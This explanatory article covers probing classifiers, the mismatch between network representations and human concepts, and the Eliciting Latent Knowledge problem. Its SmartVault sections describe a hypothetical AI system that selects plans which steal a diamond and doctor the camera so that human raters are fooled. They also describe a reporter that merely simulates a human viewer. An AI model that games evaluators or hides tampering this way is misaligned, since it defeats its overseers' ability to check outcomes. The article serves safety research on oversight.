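# Mismatch between a model's internal variables and human concepts when eliciting its knowledge

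## Models, probes and reporters

A neural network can represent more about the world than it outputs. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next word, but its internal numbers may also encode the grammatical class of every word so far. A video-prediction model outputs images, but its internal numbers may also track an object that has gone behind a wall. Two research traditions try to find out what a network represents beyond its output. *Linguistic probing* developed in computational linguistics in the mid-2010s. It measures how well a simple classifier can recover categories that linguists have already defined, such as "noun" or "past tense", from a network's internal numbers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is a problem in AI safety that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, set out in December 2021. It concerns networks whose predictions depend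 on facts that people want to know but cannot check themselves.

Both traditions use human categories to question a system that learned its own categories in training. The questions are easy to answer if the system's categories match human ones. Otherwise, the relevant information may be in the network but very hard to elicit.

### Activations, latent variables and ontologies

Weather forecasting is a good example because forecasters have precise names for what they look at, and nobody built most of those concepts into the leading neural models. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's global weather model, takes in two snapshots of the atmosphere six hours apart and outputs the state of the atmosphere six hours later. In between, it lays a mesh of 40,962 points over the globe and, in each of 16 successive layers, computes a list of 512 numbers for every point. Such a list is an *activation*, meaning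 the numbers a network computes at a given layer for a given input. Each layer computes about 21 million numbers per forecast step. A decoder then turns the final layer's activations into maps of temperature, wind, humidity and pressure.

Conventional weather forecasting programs use equations written by people to step physical quantities forward in time, so anyone reading the code can find the variable for humidity. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) write that the internal state of neural weather models "bears no obvious correspondence to observable physical quantities". They leave open whether these models have learned statistical interpolation between past weather situations, an implicit solution of the known physical equations, or a new representation of the physics.

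A model's activations can contain information about quantities that appear nowhere in its data. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on GraphCast's eighth layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents each activation using a few of its many units. One unit's activity rose and fell over the year with the extent of Arctic sea ice, and another's with Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts ice data. Sea-ice extent may therefore be a *latent variable*, a quantity that a model uses to make predictions but that is not among the observations. However, this evidence is only a correlation, and anything that follows the seasons will correlate with sea ice to some degree. MacMillan and Ouellette had better evidence for a unit that was active around tropical cyclones.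 When they turned its activity up or down during forecasts of Hurricane Ida, the predicted storm grew stronger or weaker, so the forecast depends on that unit.

"Cyclone" and "sea ice" are *human concepts*, distinctions that people can apply and answer questions about. A trained network need not organise its activations around them. Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, point out that a weather model can use any helpful relationship in its data, including ones that people have yet to discover. If a model tracked a recurring arrangement of high and low pressure that no forecaster has named, and used it to forecast wind, that arrangement would be a latent variable with no matching human concept.

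Tempest and colleagues examined GraphCast's activations around a trough, an elongated region of low pressure. They found that the dominant pattern was a pair of patches, negative to the west of the trough and positive to the east. Several of the 512 numbers contributed to this pattern, and some of them also contributed to one that followed humidity near the ground. The pair could be something new to meteorology, or it could be the north–south wind, which changes direction across a trough, in unfamiliar coordinates. Their preliminary case study does not establish which.

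An *ontology* is the set of variables or categories in which a person or a model represents the world. The word is borrowed from the branch of philosophy that studies what exists. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) used it for the model with which an artificial agent predicts the results of its actions, and considered an agent that replaces its model with a better one and whose old goals are undefined in the new terms. A forecaster's ontology contains troughs, fronts and cyclones, while GraphCast's contains whatever its lists of 512 numbers jointly encode. An *ontology mismatch* exists when there is no simple correspondence between a model's latent variables and human concepts. A complicated correspondence may still exist, such as a long formula that computes the location of every trough from GraphCast's activations.

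### What a probe computes

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict a human label from a network's activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a precedent in neuroscience, where researchers apply pattern classifiers to brain scans to decode what a brain represents at a given moment. Artificial networks have the advantage that researchers can read every unit exactly. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the term "linear classifier probe" and used such probes to compare the layers of a network. It found that a linear classifier could separate the classes more easily at deeper layers. Around the same time, several groups were training similar classifiers to recover grammatical properties of words and sentences.

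*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how to probe a model that has already learned a task, such as judging whether a text expresses positive or negative sentiment. The researcher feeds the model sentences, records the activation *x* at a chosen layer for each word, and pairs it with a human label *y*, such as 1 for a noun and 0 for a verb. The researcher then trains the probe to predict *y* from *x*. The original model's weights stay frozen, so the probe can only use information that the activations already contain.

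The commonest probe is a logistic classifier:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation *x*. The product w · x multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, *b* shifts the total, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1, so that *p* serves as the probability that the label is 1. If *b* is zero, the formula is σ(w · x). Training adjusts *w* and *b* to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p for an example labelled 1 and −ln(1 − p) for an example labelled 0, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

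For an example small enough to work by hand, suppose activations are two numbers long and a researcher has labelled four words, two nouns and two verbs. The last two columns show the probe's results after one training step.

| Word | Activation x | Label y | w · x | Probability of "noun" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (3, 1) | 1 (noun) | 2 | 0.88 |
| bread | (2, 1) | 1 (noun) | 1 | 0.73 |
| arrive | (1, 3) | 0 (verb) | −2 | 0.12 |
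| forget | (1, 2) | 0 (verb) | −1 | 0.27 |

Training starts from w = (0, 0) and b = 0, so every word gets a probability of 0.5 and the average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The slope of the total loss with respect to *w* is the sum of (p − y)x over the four words. "River" contributes (0.5 − 1) × (3, 1) = (−1.5, −0.5), "bread" (−1, −0.5), "arrive" (0.5, 1.5) and "forget" (0.5, 1), for a total of (−1.5, 1.5). Moving *w* against that slope with a step size of two-thirds gives w = (1, −1). The slope for *b* is the sum of p − y, which is zero, so *b* stays at 0. The probe now subtracts each word's second number from its first, which puts all four words on the right side of 0.5 and lowers the average loss to 0.22. Further steps would only lengthen *w* and push the probabilities towards 0 and 1, without moving the dividing line, where the two numbers are equal.

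The probe can also classify "walk", which was not among the examples. In "a long walk" the network might compute the activation (2.5, 1) for "walk", and the probe returns σ(1.5) = 0.82, indicating a noun. In "they walk home" the activation might be (1, 2.5), and the probe returns 0.18, indicating a verb. The activations differ even though the spelling is the same, because the network computes them from the context. The probe classifies "walk" correctly only because the network happens to give it activations similar to those of other words in its class.

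The same formula works outside language. MacMillan and Ouellette fitted it to maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones, and scored the results by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cyclone points a probe finds with the share of the points it flags that are correct. The best probe using one of GraphCast's 512 raw numbers scored 0.01, no better than chance, while the best using one unit of the sparse autoencoder scored 0.48. The activations did contain information about cyclones, but it lay in a combination of many numbers.

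Labels can also be "true" and "false", not just names of things. *Understanding Large Language Models* reviews an experiment in which Bürger and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish true statements from false ones using the activations of Llama-3-8B, a small language model. With some further processing of the activations, the classifier was correct on 94% of a set of unambiguous test statements. A classifier for "true" is close to what the Alignment Research Center wanted.

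### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the Center's report, is built around an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators because they are too complicated, so an AI system operates them. The core of that system is the *predictor*, the model whose knowledge people want to elicit. It takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People rate the predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then tries many sequences of actions and picks one whose predicted video looks good.

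Because the ratings are based on the predicted video, the search may select a sequence of actions that ends with the diamond gone and a doctored camera still showing it on its pedestal, or with a convincing fake in its place. The video would look normal in either case. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor could hardly predict such a video correctly without accounting for the tampering somewhere in its computation, since what a doctored camera shows depends on how someone doctored it. If so, the information the owner most needs is in the predictor's internal state but missing from its output.

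More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues object that a sufficiently sophisticated system might get round those too. They also argue that an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect a diamond from the vault itself is in an unstable position. They would rather question the system through a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human terms, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They picture it as a second "head" on the same network. The predictor first infers what is happening, then one head turns the result into a video and the other turns it into answers. A "no" would be enough to reject a plan, even if nobody understood how the tampering worked. The questions are deliberately limited to plain ones about objects in the world, excluding borderline cases.

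Training a reporter requires questions with reliable answers, which people can supply only when they can tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues take the obvious procedure as their baseline. A weak AI runs the vault, so that any tampering is crude enough for a viewer to spot, and the reporter is trained on the viewers' answers. The owner would then rely on the reporter in situations too complicated for any viewer to judge. Training might have produced a *direct translator*, which works out its answers from the predictor's latent variables, or a *human simulator*, which gives the answer a person would reach from the video.

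### When a probe is a reporter

Suppose *x* is the predictor's activation and *y* is the viewers' answer to "Is the diamond in the room?" Fitting σ(w · x + b) to *y* while keeping the predictor frozen produces a probe by the definition above. This probe is also a very limited reporter, since it can answer only one question. Researchers already use both words for the same object. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package for eliciting latent knowledge from language models. The package fits small classifiers to a model's activations and saves them under the name "reporters", and one of these is an ordinary logistic regression on labelled examples.

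Probes and reporters differ in how people use their answers. A linguist who probes a network for nouns already knows which words are nouns, so the linguist uses the probe's overall score as evidence about the network and doesn't need its answer for any particular word. The owner of the vault cares much more about the diamond than about how the network arranges its activations, and will act on the reporter's answer.

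It also matters whether anyone can check a probe's answers, and knowing how the probe is used doesn't settle that. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes probes as having moved from an analysis tool to a deployment tool. For example, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's activations to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google now runs such probes in its public Gemini products. When a probe's score passes a threshold, the system can step in before the model answers. People act on these verdicts, as the vault's owner would, but an expert can check them by reading the request and judging whether it was an attack. The researchers also had labels for kinds of prompt that were absent from training, so they could find out where their probes failed. Existing designs trained on short prompts did badly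 on long ones.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) use probes to elicit what a model knows. They say the main difficulty is getting probes to generalise to questions whose answers people cannot verify, and so cannot label for training. This is hard to study because an experimenter without the answers cannot score the probe. They therefore sorted questions by difficulty. In one test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter and scored them on the hardest quarter, whose answers they had but left out of training.

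## What linguistic probes assume about their categories

To train a probe for nouns, researchers must first decide which words count as nouns. The Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of English text that many probing experiments use, has 45 part-of-speech tags, with separate ones for singular and plural nouns. Universal Dependencies, a scheme designed to work across languages, has 17. A probe trained on either list gives every word a tag from that list, so its output cannot show whether the network sorts words in some other way.

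One limitation of probing, according to Belinkov, is that researchers can test only for properties that someone has already annotated, often in English. They also tend to choose the properties they expect to matter, which can bias their conclusions. Results can vary even for a single property if linguists describe it in different ways. They have drawn up several inventories of semantic roles, for example, which describe who does what to whom in a sentence. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) probed a multilingual version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, for these roles and found that the results depended substantially on which inventory supplied the labels.

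A supervised probe also needs a label for every training item. Annotators can provide one for nearly any English word, although Universal Dependencies has a tag, X, for words that fit none of the other 16. Labeling is much harder in the SmartVault, because nobody can label the cases that matter most.

Finally, probing assumes that a high score is evidence about the network. Scores are often high, especially for simple categories. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of research on syntax in language models, covers 147 studies that used probes. In its regression on reported accuracy, part of speech and other properties of single words raise the expected score by 12 percentage points, while negation and the argument structure of verbs each lower it by 9. Probes for part of speech therefore seem to give the best evidence that networks share our grammar.

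### What a careful prober claims

Few researchers who use probes would say that a network has a unit for "noun" just because a probe can find nouns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post by the computational linguist John Hewitt, distinguishes the hypothesis that interests researchers from the one they can test. They want to know whether a network developed its own notion of a linguistic property and encodes it to do its job better. They test whether a probe from a specified family of functions (linear ones, say), trained with a specified procedure and dataset, can predict the property from the activations on held-out examples, and do so better than from a baseline representation.

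This claim is about extraction, and every part of it can be checked. It is also modest, as Hewitt illustrates with a camera. One can train a neural network to recognise objects in a camera's photographs, but that would not show that the camera had learned to recognise them.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved a version of the same point. Let T be a word's tag, S the sentence it stands in, and BERT(S) the list of activations that BERT computes for that sentence. The mutual information I(T; S) is the amount by which knowing the sentence reduces uncertainty about the tag. Processing data can lose information but cannot add any, so

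I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)).

Now suppose that no two sentences produce the same activations, which is a mild assumption because activations are long lists of real numbers. Then some function recovers the sentence from its activations, and applying the same rule to that function gives

I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S).

BERT's activations must contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The proof does not assume that BERT has learned any grammar, so the activations of an untrained network would contain just as much, provided the network gave each sentence different activations.

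If the information is always there, a probe's success must mean that it is easy to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this reading but object that nobody had defined "easy" rigorously. The number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, since a single hidden layer can approximate any function if it is wide enough. Unrestricted translation maps have a similar problem. They also measured how much information BERT's activations add to fastText vectors, a much simpler source that assigns each word the same list of numbers wherever it occurs. BERT gave a higher estimate of information about part of speech in only five of eleven languages. In English, uncertainty about the part of speech was 3.61 bits with neither source, 0.39 given the fastText vector and 0.23 given BERT's activation. Most English words are not very ambiguous, so a probe can score well on part of speech by identifying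 the word.

### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how much of a probe's score could come from such memorising. Their *control task* keeps the sentences and the set of tags but gives each distinct word a random tag. "Walk" might get the tag for plural nouns, and it would then have that tag in both "a long walk" and "they walk home". The random tags occur about as often as the real ones.

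No network can have learned the control task's labels in training, because the experimenters made them up afterwards. A probe can still learn them if it can identify each word from its activation and has enough capacity to store a label for each word. Its accuracy on words in its training set therefore measures how well it can memorise, while on other words it can do no better than chance. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

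They tried several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that predates BERT:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on real tags. But the large probe does almost as well on meaningless labels, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is poor evidence that ELMo's activations group words by part of speech. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units lowers accuracy by a tenth of a point and nearly quadruples selectivity. Dropout, which disables random units during training and is the usual remedy for overfitting, did not reliably help.

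Selectivity can also change which layer of a network appears to represent a category better. A linear probe predicts real tags slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). One explanation is that the first layer is closer to the input, so the probe can more easily identify the word and rely on its identity. Hewitt and Liang say only that the result reopens the question of which layer is better.

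Some researchers object to subtracting the control score. Pimentel and colleagues question why a probe should lose credit for memorising when people also have to memorise words to learn a language. They add that the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table with a guess for unfamiliar words, which makes the task an odd standard for judging a probe of grammar. Belinkov notes that the method suits properties of words, but that it is unclear how to extend it to properties of whole sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) elicited tags by prompting the model and scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By this measure, prompting would be the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests had pointed the opposite way. The paper concludes that one cannot simply attribute all control accuracy to the probe. Hewitt and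 Liang's figures also suggest this, since the same linear probe scored about six points lower on random tags when applied one layer higher.

Selectivity is therefore a rough check that can catch a probe capable of learning nearly anything. It remains standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of interpretability research, still presents it that way. But it doesn't test whether the network itself uses the probe's categories. A probe may be highly selective for the 45 Penn tags while the network divides words differently, in a way that happens to make those tags easy to compute.

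Selectivity also does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. Belinkov describes two tests of this with different results. Giulianelli and colleagues nudged a language model's activations in the direction that improved a probe's predictions of grammatical number, and the model then did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations by repeatedly training linear probes and deleting the directions they relied on. A high probe score for a property did not guarantee that removing it would make the model's word predictions much worse.

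*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared probes with behaviour across models. The probes recovered which word depends grammatically on which. The behavioural test checked whether a model gave an acceptable sentence a higher probability than an unacceptable one paired with it. A model's probe accuracy did not clearly predict its accuracy on the pairs, either overall or for individual grammatical phenomena.

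### Categories that nobody supplied

To find out how a network divides up language, researchers can leave the categories unspecified and see which ones appear. Two groups tried this on BERT and its contemporaries in the early 2020s. Those models are now small and old, so the results about them are of historical interest, but the methods are still in use.

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, took away most of a probe's labels and kept a single yes-or-no question. Their method, *latent subclass learning*, changes the formula of the ordinary probe, σ(w · x), to

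P(y = 1 | x) = σ( log Σᵢ e^(Wᵢ · x) ), summing over i = 1, …, N.

The probe now has N lists of weights, W₁ to W_N, instead of the single list *w*. Each list corresponds to one latent class, and Michael and colleagues set N to 32. The activation *x* has a score of Wᵢ · x for class i. If Z is the sum of the exponentials of these scores, the formula becomes Z / (1 + Z), so a high score for any one of the 32 classes brings the result close to 1, meaning "yes". With N = 1, this is the ordinary probe.

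Suppose a probe has to distinguish the words in the earlier example from punctuation marks, and has two classes, with W₁ = (1, 0) and W₂ = (0, 1). "River", whose activation is (3, 1), scores 3 in class 1 and 1 in class 2, so Z is about 22.8 and the probability of "word" is 0.96. "Arrive", at (1, 3), has the reverse scores and the same probability. For a comma at (−2, −2), the probability is 0.21. The training labels put "river" and "arrive" together, but "river" scores higher in class 1, as "bread" would, and "arrive" scores higher in class 2, as "forget" would. The probe has separated nouns from verbs, although the labels didn't distinguish them.

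A probe could also answer the question by putting every example in one class. To discourage that, Michael and colleagues added two penalties to the training loss. One grows when a batch of examples falls mostly into a few classes, and the other grows when a single example is spread over several classes. When weighted equally, as in the main experiments, the penalties push the probe to make its classes as informative as possible about the activations, but also to make many classes whether or not the activations have natural divisions. The number of classes is therefore weak evidence about a network. Agreement between a class and a familiar category is much stronger evidence, because the probe had to form that category without being given it.

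In one task, the probe predicted whether two words in a sentence have a direct grammatical link. Annotators had also marked the type of each link, such as subject or object, but the probe was not given these types. Michael and colleagues compared the probe's classes with the annotated types using B-cubed, which calculates precision and recall for each word pair. Precision is the share of pairs in the same class that have the same human label, and recall is the share of pairs with that label that are in the same class. F1 combines the averages of both into a number between 0 and 1.

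For BERT-large, the larger of the two original BERT models, F1 was 0.19 without direct training on the link types. A probe trained directly on them reached 0.84, and putting everything into one class would have scored 0.11. The gap between 0.19 and 0.84 shows that most of the agreement came from training on the labels. Someone who saw only the 0.84 might easily have concluded that BERT sorts grammatical links as linguists do.

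The unsupervised classes matched the annotators' more closely on names and other expressions such as dates and quantities, with an F1 of 0.50 for both BERT-large and ELMo. A supervised probe on BERT scored 0.87. ELMo had a clear class for people (0.81), whereas BERT tended to group people with countries and nationalities. BERT was better at dates (0.70). The annotation scheme separates cardinals ("three") from ordinals ("third"), but both models' classes separated small numbers, up to about seven, from large ones and grouped the small ones with the ordinals.

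The probe found finer semantic roles in BERT than the human annotators used. The annotators' labels were equivalent to about 9 evenly used categories, and BERT's classes to about 19. For the label that usually marks the doer of an action, precision was 0.52 and recall only 0.17, so the probe had split doers among several fairly pure classes. Linguists also draw finer distinctions than these labels show. In PropBank, the scheme behind the labels, the meaning of a core role depends on the verb, and other linguists have proposed inventories with more specific roles.

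Michael and colleagues describe their test as high in specificity and low in power. If it finds a familiar category without labels, that category is probably important in the activations, but a category it misses may still be there. BERT's 0.19 is therefore weak evidence that it lacked our types of grammatical link, and stronger evidence that a supervised score cannot establish whether it had them.

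### Clusters in BERT

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) grouped BERT's activations without using linguistic labels. They recorded the activation for each of about 210,000 word occurrences from news text, leaving out grammatical words such as "the" and very rare or very frequent words. A clustering algorithm started with each occurrence in its own cluster and repeatedly merged the clusters whose union would be most compact, until 1,000 remained. The researchers then tagged the words automatically and counted a cluster as matching a human category if at least 90% of its members belonged to that category.

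In BERT's final layer, 30% of the clusters matched a part-of-speech tag. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the tags into nine broad ones, about 50% matched. So roughly a fifth of the clusters mixed tags from the same broad category, and about half did not match even a broad one. The next best match was with capitalisation, at 23%.

Under this rule, a cluster can also match a tag when it covers only part of the human category. One cluster held decimal numbers used as percentages, and another held decimals used for sums of money. Both match the tag for cardinal numbers, so both count toward the 30%.

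People could still find meaning in the remaining clusters. Three annotators examined 279 clusters and judged 87% of them meaningful, in the loose sense that they could name something the words had in common. Most of the names described meaning rather than grammar. There were groups of soccer players and baseball players, places in Germany, and animals of the land, sea and air. One cluster put "Moms" and "Granny" together with "housekeeper" and "Nanny". People can understand these groupings once they see them, but nobody had listed them as linguistic categories to probe for.

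Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, applied the procedure to every layer of seven models. They compared the clusters with much the same human categories as Dalvi and colleagues had used, which include word endings, recurring letter sequences and entries from a thesaurus-like database as well as grammatical tags. Between 44% and 72% of a model's clusters matched one of these categories. The multilingual model XLM-R had the highest share, largely because it splits words into many small pieces, and up to 48% of its clusters matched a shared letter sequence. Categories for a word's syntactic role matched at most 14% of clusters in any model. A model's agreement with human categories also had little to do with its capability, since XLNet had the lowest agreement but outperformed BERT on a standard set of language tasks.

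Researchers have since applied these methods to newer models and other kinds of text. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) clustered the activations of models trained on program code, compared the clusters with the programming language's syntactic categories, and had students and then GPT-4o name 500 of the clusters. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025) learned a dictionary of 2,000 recurring activation patterns at each layer of Meta's LLaMA-3 as it processed Jane Austen's *Emma*. Some patterns correlated with part of speech, most strongly in the earlier layers.

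### Part of speech in a sparse autoencoder

The most detailed recent evidence on a textbook category comes from *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, September 2026). They studied LLaMA-3-8B using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of tool MacMillan and Ouellette applied to GraphCast. The autoencoder rewrites each list of 4,096 numbers from layer 30, close to the model's output, in terms of 131,072 units called *SAE features*. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing, so an SAE is a sensible place to look for a "noun" unit.

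Bondielli and colleagues ran the model on an English corpus of about 250,000 words and punctuation marks with hand-checked Universal Dependencies tags. They first trained an ordinary probe on the SAE features, which recovered the tags with an accuracy of 0.88. With random labels, following Hewitt and Liang, accuracy was 0.54, so selectivity was 34 points. Recognising individual words explains a fair amount of the score but not all of it.

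To find the features responsible, they next trained a separate probe for each of the 17 tags, with a penalty that drives most weights to zero, and ranked the features by how strongly each counted in favour of the tag. They then added features to a group in ranked order until at least one was active on 95% of the words with that tag. The group for coordinating conjunctions ("and", "or") has 4 features, the one for nouns 34 and the one for adjectives 81. Together, the 17 groups contain 498 features, 12% of which belong to more than one group.

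These 498 features contain nearly all the information the probe needs. A classifier given only these features reached 0.87 in cross-validation, while one given randomly chosen features instead reached 0.24. The information is therefore concentrated in a very small part of the SAE, but not as one feature per category.

The groups are not exclusive either. To measure this, Bondielli and colleagues defined the *distinctiveness* of a tag c as

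D(c) = M(c, c) / Σ M(c, c′), summing over all 17 tags c′.

M(c, c′) is the share of words tagged c that activate at least one feature from the group for c′. D would be 1 for nouns if they activated only the noun group, and 1/17, or about 0.06, if they activated all 17 groups equally often. The mean of D over all tags was 0.27 on text that was not used to select the features.

The sum below the line has a meaning of its own, because it equals the average number of groups that a word of that class activates. It follows from the published figures:

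| Tag | Features in its group | Distinctiveness | Groups active per word, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition | 16 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| Noun | 34 | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| Adjective | 81 | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| Coordinating conjunction | 4 | 0.26 | 3.7 |
| Interjection | 38 | 0.09 | 9.9 |

A typical noun therefore activates the noun group and nearly two others. Many of the overlaps make linguistic sense. The noun and verb groups overlap on words such as "drink", which can be either, and adjectives tend to activate noun features, perhaps because English often uses one noun to modify another. The interjections are a mixed group partly because annotators sometimes label "like", "well" and "God" as interjections, so the poor fit may be due to the human category as much as to the model.

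Some of the overlap may come from the measure, which counts a feature as active at any strength above zero. A faint response to the wrong class therefore counts as much as a strong response to the right one. A classifier can take strength into account, which helps explain how it can reach an accuracy of 0.87 even though the groups overlap.

The study has other limits, most of which Bondielli and colleagues point out. It covers one model, one autoencoder and one language, and its main analysis used a single layer. Repeating the analysis at layers 2 and 15 produced similar totals of 530 and 501 features, with a mean distinctiveness of 0.15 and 0.32, so the groups overlap at all three layers but by varying amounts. The researchers did not alter the features to see whether the model's output would change, so the study does not show whether LLaMA uses them for grammar.

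Simpler probes matched or beat the SAE, which scored 0.88. A probe on the raw activations of layer 30 scored 0.92, and one on the model's embedding layer also scored 0.88. The embedding layer looks up a fixed list of numbers for each piece of text before the network takes any context into account, so most of what the probes recovered was there from the start. This fits what Pimentel and colleagues had found with BERT, and it makes 0.88 a poor measure of what the network computes. Bondielli and colleagues value the SAE for showing which features a category depends on, and claim no advantage for it as a probe.

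Their result is an example of a category that can be recovered from a network without being one of its own units. A simple classifier can easily find nouns in LLaMA, yet the best available decomposition of its activations contains no noun feature and no group of features reserved for nouns. SAE features depend on how the autoencoder was trained, however, so they may not be the network's own units either. Even if a better decomposition contained a unit for "noun", the probe's accuracy would not have been the evidence for it. Uncertainty about whether a category is one of the network's own units is a smaller problem for a linguist than for someone who must act on a reporter's answer.

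### A causal test of singular and plural

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, ran the kind of intervention that the part-of-speech study lacks. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, a very small language model, and looked for features that affect whether it continues a phrase such as "the men in the park" with "are" or "is". Removing the plural features from the activation of a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural ones.

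The corresponding singular features had much less influence. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the model marks plural and treats singular as the default, which linguists call a privative system. They found similar results in two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. The plural features did not follow the textbook division either. One seemed specific to nouns for groups of people, such as "children", and another mattered only when other words came between the subject and the verb. Some of the features that marked plural nouns in Pythia had no effect on the verb, so a probe could draw on features that play no part in agreement.

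A probe for grammatical number would have missed the asymmetry. It outputs a probability *p* that a noun is plural and treats 1 − *p* as the probability that it is singular. The probe could be equally accurate on a network that marks both singular and plural and on one that marks only the plural, because the two-way choice was built into the labels.

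## The argument that a reporter may fail to translate

A probe for grammatical number can give the right answer for every noun even if it misses how the network marks number. Christiano and colleagues describe a worse outcome, in which a reporter agrees with every label in training but later gives a false answer about the diamond. To make the case precise, they use Bayes nets to model how the predictor works and how the people who label the training examples think.

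### Two Bayes nets with different nodes

A *Bayes net* is a set of variables, called nodes, with arrows between them. An arrow from "rain" to "wet grass" means that the probability of wet grass depends on whether it rained. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of a complete state of the world.

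A person watching the vault's camera might have a net with three yes-or-no nodes, in which "theft" and "tampering" both point to "video shows the diamond". Suppose this person gives theft a probability of 0.1 and tampering 0.01, and is sure the video will show the diamond unless there is a theft without tampering. The state with a theft, tampering and a diamond on the video then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.001. The states without a theft have a total probability of 0.9, and the video shows the diamond in all of them.

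*Inference* in a Bayes net means fixing the observed nodes and computing probabilities for the rest. If the viewer sees the diamond on the video, the probability that nobody stole it is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.001), or about 0.999. With three nodes, the viewer could check all eight combinations of values. Each additional yes-or-no node doubles that number, so inference in a large net usually has to be approximate.

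The predictor in this model performs inference in a very large net. It fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and the planned actions, infers a joint probability distribution over all the other nodes, and outputs the probabilities for the rest of the video. The net's nodes could be as coarse as "Is the diamond in the room?" or as fine as the voltage on a particular wire. The people who label training examples see the actions and both parts of the video, infer values for the nodes in their own net, and use the relevant nodes to answer the question.

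Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the two nets have different nodes. The human net has one node for where the diamond is, with possible values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a node for every position (x, y, z) in space, and the value of each node is whatever is at that position. A room ten metres square and three metres high, with positions one centimetre apart, would need 300 million nodes.

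The translation map is nevertheless short. A program can loop over the positions until it finds the diamond, check which of the human options that position falls under, and set the human node accordingly. Because the predictor infers probabilities, the program has to add them up. If we treat the diamond as filling a single position,

P(inside the SmartVault) = Σ P(diamond at (x, y, z)), summing over the positions inside the vault.

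"Inside a robber's pack" is harder to compute, because a pack is not a fixed region of space. To find the pack, the program would need a rule for recognising one from what is at the surrounding positions. Even in this simple example, some human concepts are much easier to compute from positions than others.

### One theft, two answers

A direct translator applies a map like this for each human node it needs, then answers from the nodes a person would use. A human simulator takes only the first part of the video, the planned actions and the predicted second part from the predictor. It then uses these to perform inference in the human net, as a viewer would.

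Suppose the vault's search procedure is evaluating a plan that opens a service hatch to a thief and feeds the camera an old recording of the diamond. The actions are too complicated for a viewer to follow. The predictor computes their effects and assigns a probability of 0.02 to positions of the diamond inside the vault, 0.95 to positions inside the thief's pack and 0.03 to positions abroad. It also correctly predicts that the video will show the diamond on its pedestal.

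Someone then asks whether the diamond is in the room. The direct translator adds up the probabilities, gets 0.02 for the vault and answers "no". The human simulator enters the predicted video into the viewer's three-node net, gets a probability of 0.999 that nobody stole the diamond, and answers "yes". Both reporters use the same predictor, which has inferred the theft, but the human simulator doesn't use that part of the predictor's computation.

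The two would agree in simpler situations, where a viewer can tell what happened:

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: "Is it in the room?" | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| Theft with crude tampering | A thief taping a photograph over the lens | No | No |
| Theft with hidden tampering | The diamond | No | Yes |

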